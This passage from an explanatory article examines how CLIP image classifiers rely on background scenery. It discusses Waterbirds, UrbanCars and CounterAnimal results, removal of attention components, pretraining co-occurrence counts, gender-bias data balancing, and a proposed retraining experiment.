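The background effect fell to almost nothing in three models and by about three-quarters in ViT-B/16. This is much better evidence of reduced reliance on the background than the higher scores are. The bird effect also rose in every model, which per-background offsets could not achieve. Because effects are measured relative to the noise, this rise may mean that the correction also removed variation between forests.

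Even here, worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to how much of the shortcut remains. ViT-H/14's background effect is about as close to zero as ViT-L/14's, but its worst-group accuracy is 19 points lower, at 63%. The correction did not change its offset towards "landbird", and its worst group is now waterbirds on water, the group that the background used to help. Adding the best constant to its margins would raise worst-group accuracy to about 83%. A reader who saw only the 63% might conclude that the correction had left much of the shortcut in place.

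As a control, Peng and colleagues also replaced the scenes with random vectors. This changed average accuracy by less than 2 points for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and lowered it by 17 points for ViT-B/16 and 8 points for ViT-H/14. Real scenes raised it in all four models. The gain therefore depends on what the vectors represent, though the paper reports only average accuracy for this test. However, the team picked the 16 scene categories for its photographs to suit Waterbirds, including the bamboo forests, broadleaf forests and natural lakes from which Sagawa and colleagues took their backgrounds.

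### Removing components inside CLIP

These corrections all start from the finished embedding. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* instead changes the parts of the network that produce it. In a vision transformer, the final embedding is a sum of contributions from many components, mainly attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. The team looked for components that carry information about location.

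They described "location" with words such as "sea", "beach", "forest" and "marsh", and measured on ImageNet photographs how closely each component's contribution followed the whole embedding along the directions of those words. They chose the ten components that were most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the Waterbirds images. Each of the ten then makes the same contribution to every embedding. Using the average instead of zero avoids shifting all the margins in one direction.

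The team tested a ViT-B/16 in this way on its rebuilt Waterbirds images, which have no stray birds in the backgrounds.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |

Both mismatched groups improved by more than 20 points, and both matched groups lost about 10. A change in the overall offset can't produce this pattern, because it would help one class and hurt the other. The losses suggest that CLIP had been getting some waterbirds on water right only because of the water. In the margin model, the background effect fell from 1.46 to 0.32, while the bird effect (1.57 to 1.64) and the offset (−0.07 to −0.04) hardly changed.

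The four accuracies alone would not distinguish component removal from a method like TIE, because the best pair of background offsets for the same model would produce a similar pattern and a worst-group accuracy of about 77%. But component removal also provides evidence about how the background affects the decision. The team chose the components by their response to location words on other photographs, without using Waterbirds labels, and did not tell the model which background an image had. Most of the background effect still disappeared, so it must have passed largely through parts of CLIP that represent scenery. That would be surprising if the effect were mainly due to pasted edges or poorly visible birds.

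The separation between scenery and birds is imperfect. The study counts only what each component adds directly to the embedding, not what it passes on to later components, so some information about the background can still reach the embedding. Replacing ten components unrelated to location would be a good control, because it would show how much accuracy changes when any ten are replaced.

Results also vary between models and tasks. Peng and colleagues tested an earlier method that removes attention heads. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23 points for ViT-L/14 but only 4 for ViT-B/32. On UrbanCars, which pastes cars onto city and country backgrounds, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on cars with mismatched backgrounds from 37.2% to 50.8%. But accuracy on cars in their usual surroundings fell from 82.0% to 58.0%, and the overall average fell by 9 points. The heads it removed there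 probably also carried information about the cars.

Scenery may count towards "waterbird" because CLIP learned where seabirds live or because the class name contains "water", and component removal does not show which. Repeating the experiment with species names instead of the class names would help to separate these explanations. If removing the same ten components then made little difference, the class names would be the more likely cause.

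## Comparing pretraining data and testing on CLIP's own errors

To show that CLIP uses lake backgrounds because waterbirds and water appear together on the web, researchers have to find that correlation in its pretraining data. They also have to show that the background effect depends on it, ideally by changing the data and retraining.

The correlation itself is simple to define. Let n(waterbird, water) be the number of training pictures that show a waterbird with water behind it, and likewise for the other three combinations. Then

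odds ratio = [n(waterbird, water) × n(landbird, land)] / [n(waterbird, land) × n(landbird, water)]

An odds ratio of 1 means the background carries no information about the bird. In the Waterbirds training split, the ratio is about 359. If 80% of waterbird photographs and 20% of landbird photographs on the web showed water, the ratio there would be 16. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual ratio for OpenAI's CLIP because OpenAI has not released the training data, but they could calculate it for models trained on open collections such as LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs.

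### A survey of 194 models

Comparing existing models takes fewer resources. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published scores for 194 public models from CLIP and related families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models' 24 training datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The team tested every model on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars.

The classes in UrbanCars are city cars and country cars. Each picture also has two planted shortcuts, a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups. The prompts use types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", so they don't refer to the scenery, unlike "waterbird".

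The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better on the worst group of UrbanCars, whereas models trained on more data tended to do better on all three tests. Large models often also have more training data and newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of the vision transformer. They found 11 sets of such models, which give 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on the worst group of CelebA and 4.2 lower on that of UrbanCars.

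The loss on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size hurts accuracy. The 26 differences range from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24, so an average of −4.2 could easily be chance. The average loss also comes from the nine pairs trained on WebLI, a Google dataset, which average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. Individual models' scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests that each group has 125 images and that each score has a margin of error of about 9 points at 50% accuracy.

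### Which findings survive different offsets

All 194 models received the same prompts, but each has its own text encoder, so the same words can place the decision boundary differently for each model. Such differences in offset can reverse a ranking by worst-group accuracy, as the margin model showed for Waterbirds.

The findings about the scores themselves still hold. With these prompts, larger models do not reliably do better on UrbanCars, and ImageNet accuracy predicts the UrbanCars score poorly (rank correlation 0.27). Three models with 83% to 85% on ImageNet scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups. But the 31.2% could come from a strong bias towards predicting one type of car, so it does not show that this model relies most on scenery or extra objects.

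Sarridis and colleagues repeated the CelebA and UrbanCars tests with 80 prompt templates. The correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be statistically significant if the 194 models were independent. The correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. So the finding about data size is less sensitive to the template than the claim that model size is irrelevant. But averaging templates does not remove a model's offset, because the words for the cars still affect it.

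One result is harder to attribute to offsets. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both the background and the extra object agreed with the car, but only 0.16 when both disagreed. In the margin model, an offset lowers the z-value of the worse class by the same amount in both cases, so it should weaken both correlations. Larger models may exploit context better, as Sarridis and colleagues conclude, or they may simply have less noise in their margins. Less noise raises accuracy when the average margin is well on the correct side of the boundary, but barely changes it when the average margin is close to zero, which may be the case when both shortcuts mislead.

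### Dataset size and curation do not measure a correlation

In their survey, Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point gap in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars to "curation alone", meaning the selection of better image-text pairs from a web crawl. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%.

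Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated and of similar size, but its models averaged only 49.7%. DFNDR-2B and the MobileCLIP2 model family come from the same earlier paper, and that family averages 80.1%, so the dataset's result may largely reflect one model design. The averages for the other datasets also combine different designs. The next table compares six datasets using vision transformers of the same base size.

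| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | All models with this data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.5% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | 54.1% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | 62.2% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | 60.3% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | 48.7% |

With ViT-B/16, CommonCrawl-2.5B comes second and beats the curated DataComp-1B by almost 10 points. With ViT-B/32, the two are about equal. CommonCrawl-2.5B's overall average is low because of its larger models, including one size that scored only 26.8%. OpenAI's data does worst in the first two columns, but the ranking of the others depends on the architecture.

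Even if dataset size or curation reliably affected worst-group accuracy, that would not identify a correlation in the pretraining data. Doubling a dataset by adding pictures in the same proportions leaves its odds ratio unchanged, but could still raise worst-group accuracy by teaching the model to recognise cars better. Curation could raise or lower the odds ratio. For example, DataComp's filter keeps the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as a good match. If that model associates gulls with the sea, the filter may discard pictures of gulls in car parks and strengthen the correlation. To connect the survey to pretraining correlations, researchers would need to count how often each type of car appears in cities and in the country in each dataset.

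### Building a test from CLIP's mistakes

UrbanCars and Waterbirds contain correlations that their makers chose. Wang and colleagues instead started from backgrounds on which CLIP did badly and built CounterAnimal in four steps.

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
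2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear photographs by hand.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph as water, snow, grass, sky or one of ten other types.
4. They classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using "A photo of" and each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

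The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. In the team's main example, CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. (ImageNet also calls the animal an "ice bear". If the prompt used that name, it mentioned the scenery, much as "waterbird" does.) For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

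Across all animals, the CLIP model used to choose the groups lost 30.2 points between the easy and hard groups. The other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested lost less, but all lost several points. With the same training data, ViT-B/16 lost 20.9 points and ViT-L/14 lost 17.6. The largest model trained on LAION-2B lost 10.6. Among ImageNet-trained networks, losses ranged from 7.7 points for a large modern network to 20.3 for AlexNet, from 2012.

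Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. The difference is smaller between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, both get about 73% of the easy photographs right and score 56.6% and 56.1% on the hard ones. The ImageNet advantage is clearer among stronger models. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scores 85.0% on the easy photographs and 75.0% on the hard ones, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 85.4% and 70.3%.

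The results also conflict with the 194-model survey. On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops, but more pretraining data made little difference. Switching from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by only 1 point for ViT-B/16 and 2 points for ViT-L/14. Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite on UrbanCars. The CounterAnimal study measured the difference between two accuracies in a 1,000-class task, while the UrbanCars study measured the lowest accuracy in a two-class task, so neither result is a general law about how CLIP acquires shortcuts.

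### What happens when one model chooses the cases

Choosing groups by a model's errors makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose that CLIP's true accuracy on an animal is 60% against each of two backgrounds. With groups of CounterAnimal's average size, the measured accuracies would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time, purely by chance. The selection rule would then keep the animal, label the background with the higher measured accuracy "easy" and count the difference as a loss of accuracy. This would happen more often with more than two backgrounds.

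Chance alone cannot produce an average loss of 30 points, but selection exaggerates it. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with the average of 80 templates, the loss of the model used to choose the groups fell by 6.7 points, to 23.5. For two other ViT-B/32 models, the same change reduced the loss by only 3 to 4 points. The team concluded that the procedure had overfitted mainly to the prompt, not to the particular CLIP model.

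The losses persist when the encoder or the pretraining dataset changes, so they are not peculiar to one model. This is good evidence against chance, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the hard photographs are difficult for some other reason, because a half-hidden vulture is difficult for every model.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the selection, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the easy and hard groups. The resulting set, CounterAnimal-I, is more informative about the comparison with ImageNet models.

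| Model | Loss when CLIP chose (points) | Loss when the ImageNet model chose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The ranking now reverses for models of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues see this as confirmation that the two kinds of model learn different shortcuts from different data. But selection would produce the same reversal if each kind of model had its own weak spots, whether or not they involve the background. Averaging the two columns gives equal weight to the selections based on each kind of model. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 then loses 21.7 points and the ImageNet-trained one 19.2, so the difference between them shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.5, and most of the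 loss is common to both.

### Similar species, viewpoint and scale

In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues challenged the assumption that backgrounds must cause the lower accuracy on the hard photographs. Easy and hard photographs can also differ in pose, distance and viewpoint. Flamingos, for example, hold different poses in the two groups.

Their evidence comes from the region-hiding method that attributed only 6% to 7% of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background. Each region is a cluster of patches with similar embeddings, and the method hides it by blocking the network's attention to those patches. When the influential regions lay mostly within an automatically drawn outline of the animal, the team asked the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike. By this procedure, 60.4% of the errors were confusions between similar classes.

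The method also found correct answers that depended on the background. CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, from the water around it. Accuracy can therefore be misleading in both directions, since using the scenery can make a photograph easy for CLIP to classify.

To vary one factor at a time, the team built the COVAR benchmark. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made versions of each picture with a different scale, viewpoint, orientation, position or crop, bringing the total to 396,000.

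| OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COVAR | Accuracy | Share of errors attributed to the background |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New backgrounds and changed viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New backgrounds and changed scale | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy without making the background much more important. Changing the scale also halved accuracy, but it doubled the share of errors attributed to the background. The effect of scale is therefore not fully separate from that of the background, since CLIP seems to rely more on the background when the object is small. COVAR shows that viewpoint and scale can matter a great deal, but it does not measure how much they differ between the easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal. Measuring that would require labelling the viewpoint and size of the animal in those photographs.

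COVAR also gives a reason to doubt the low percentages. Changing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Yet only 15.6% of CLIP's errors were attributed to the background, which at an error rate of 47.8% is about 7.5 points. Part of the difference may come from objects that the editing model damaged, and the rest may come from assigning each error to a single cause. Suppose that snow had been helping CLIP tell polar bears from brown bears, and that it picks the wrong species when the bear is on grass. The method correctly records a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have labeled the same bear correctly on snow.

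The 60.4% figure therefore does not refute Wang and colleagues. A paired test on these animals, like the one described for Waterbirds, would show how often the background changes CLIP's answer.

### Counting what occurs together

Wang and colleagues tried to check the web data on a small scale. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of over 5 billion image-text pairs, for each animal's name and counted the two backgrounds in the 100 closest images. For polar bears, 17 images showed snow and one showed grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed and less common for seven, including the arctic fox (23 on snow, 26 on grass).

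This is direct evidence that the easy backgrounds tend to be the common ones, but many of the counts are tiny. If the search tool ranks images by CLIP embeddings, it will also tend to return images that are most typical by CLIP's own measure, so the sample may reflect CLIP's associations as well as the data. And the number of polar bears on snow doesn't establish a correlation by itself, because snow helps to identify a polar bear only if it is less common behind the animals that CLIP might confuse with polar bears.

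Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted on a much larger scale. They went through the captions of LAION-400M and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of words:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the two words share a caption. PMI is positive if they do so more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so words don't look related just because they are common. Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object, and classified them with a CLIP model trained on the same data. Accuracy correlated strongly with PMI (r = 0.97). It was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

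An image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, so they also pasted small pictures of second objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), but the difference between the extremes was still 10 points. These experiments connect CLIP's errors to counts from its own training data, which none of the Waterbirds studies do. However, they vary only the test images, not the training data, so pairs that rarely share a caption could differ in other ways that make the pictures harder.

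The same counts could be made for birds. For a gull, a sparrow, the sea and a forest, the separate word frequencies cancel, and the four PMI values combine into the logarithm of an odds ratio:

log odds ratio = PMI(gull, sea) + PMI(sparrow, forest) − PMI(gull, forest) − PMI(sparrow, sea)

Captions often leave out the background, so a better count would take the bird from the caption and the scenery from the image. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for gender in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, automatically labelling the perceived gender of people in more than 100 million images. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed people of only one gender, and calculated what share showed women. They compared that share with how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed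 the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

A straight line through these points explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the photographs used to test CLIP. The abstract describes this as predicting 60–70% of CLIP's gender bias, but the figure refers to differences between words, not to a share of any one association. For CelebA, the next step is to count women and men in the pretraining images whose captions mention blond hair. A strong skew towards women would support the idea that CLIP learned an association between gender and hair colour, but it would not show that this association causes the errors on the worst group.

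### Changing the data and retraining

Training on altered data gives much stronger evidence of a cause. In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues removed the correlation between perceived gender and occupation from WebLI by dropping about 10% of the examples. They trained more than 150 models on the original and altered data, most of them on a billion image-text pairs.

They used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, in their largest comparison. They showed it one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation, such as nurse. The table gives the largest difference, over all occupations, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

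| Test photographs | Original data (points) | Balanced data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Removing the correlation from the data weakened the association, so the data had helped to cause it. But the association weakened by only 12% to 28%, possibly because of indirect links. Even if the data shows male and female pilots equally often, cockpits resemble other machines, and pictures of machines may show mostly men. The team tried to break such links by also balancing related things, such as computers and briefcases. In the smaller models, this made the association with occupation worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

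The association also changed gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, whether the balanced data came first or last. A short round of corrective training at the end is therefore a poor substitute for balancing the data from the start.

For backgrounds, the nearest equivalent is Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 73.1% of pictures correctly with the usual colours and 71.2% when each object had another's colour. Afterwards, the figures were 97.9% and 21.0%, so the artificial correlation widened the gap from 1.9 to 76.9 percentage points. But plain colours and nine classes are far simpler than web photographs, and a correlation may have much more influence in a short final round of training than when it is scattered through hundreds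 of millions of pairs.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled the pretraining data by training CLIP models on purpose-built datasets. They varied the range of visual domains and which classes appeared in each. One question was whether CLIP can recognise a class in a domain where it has seen only other classes. This is like recognising a gull in a forest after seeing only other birds there. Training on diverse domains proved essential, but even then this ability could be surprisingly weak.

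### An experiment for Waterbirds

Together, these methods suggest an experiment that would test the usual explanation of Waterbirds errors directly.

1. Count birds and backgrounds in an open dataset such as LAION-400M, using the images as well as the captions, and compute the odds ratio.
2. Make several versions of the dataset by dropping bird pictures. One version has an odds ratio of 1, one has a higher ratio than the original, and a control version loses the same number of bird pictures at random. Every version keeps the same number of pictures of each species, so that no model simply sees fewer gulls.
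3. Train the same CLIP architecture from scratch on each version, with several random seeds.
4. Paste the same birds onto land and water backgrounds and measure how far each model's margin moves, first with "landbird" and "waterbird" as the class names and then with species names.

Training many models is expensive, but a large laboratory could do it: Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained 150. A cheaper version might use smaller models, like the CLIP that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained on 12 million captioned images, provided the data contain enough birds.

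If the web correlation causes the background effect, the effect should grow with the odds ratio, and any effect that remains at a ratio of 1 needs another explanation. If the remaining effect disappears when species names replace the usual class names, those class names are the likely cause. If it persists, indirect links could be responsible, since gulls may still appear with boats and boats with water. The gender results suggest that such links can preserve much of an association, so even if the usual explanation is right, the effect would most likely shrink but not disappear at a ratio of 1.
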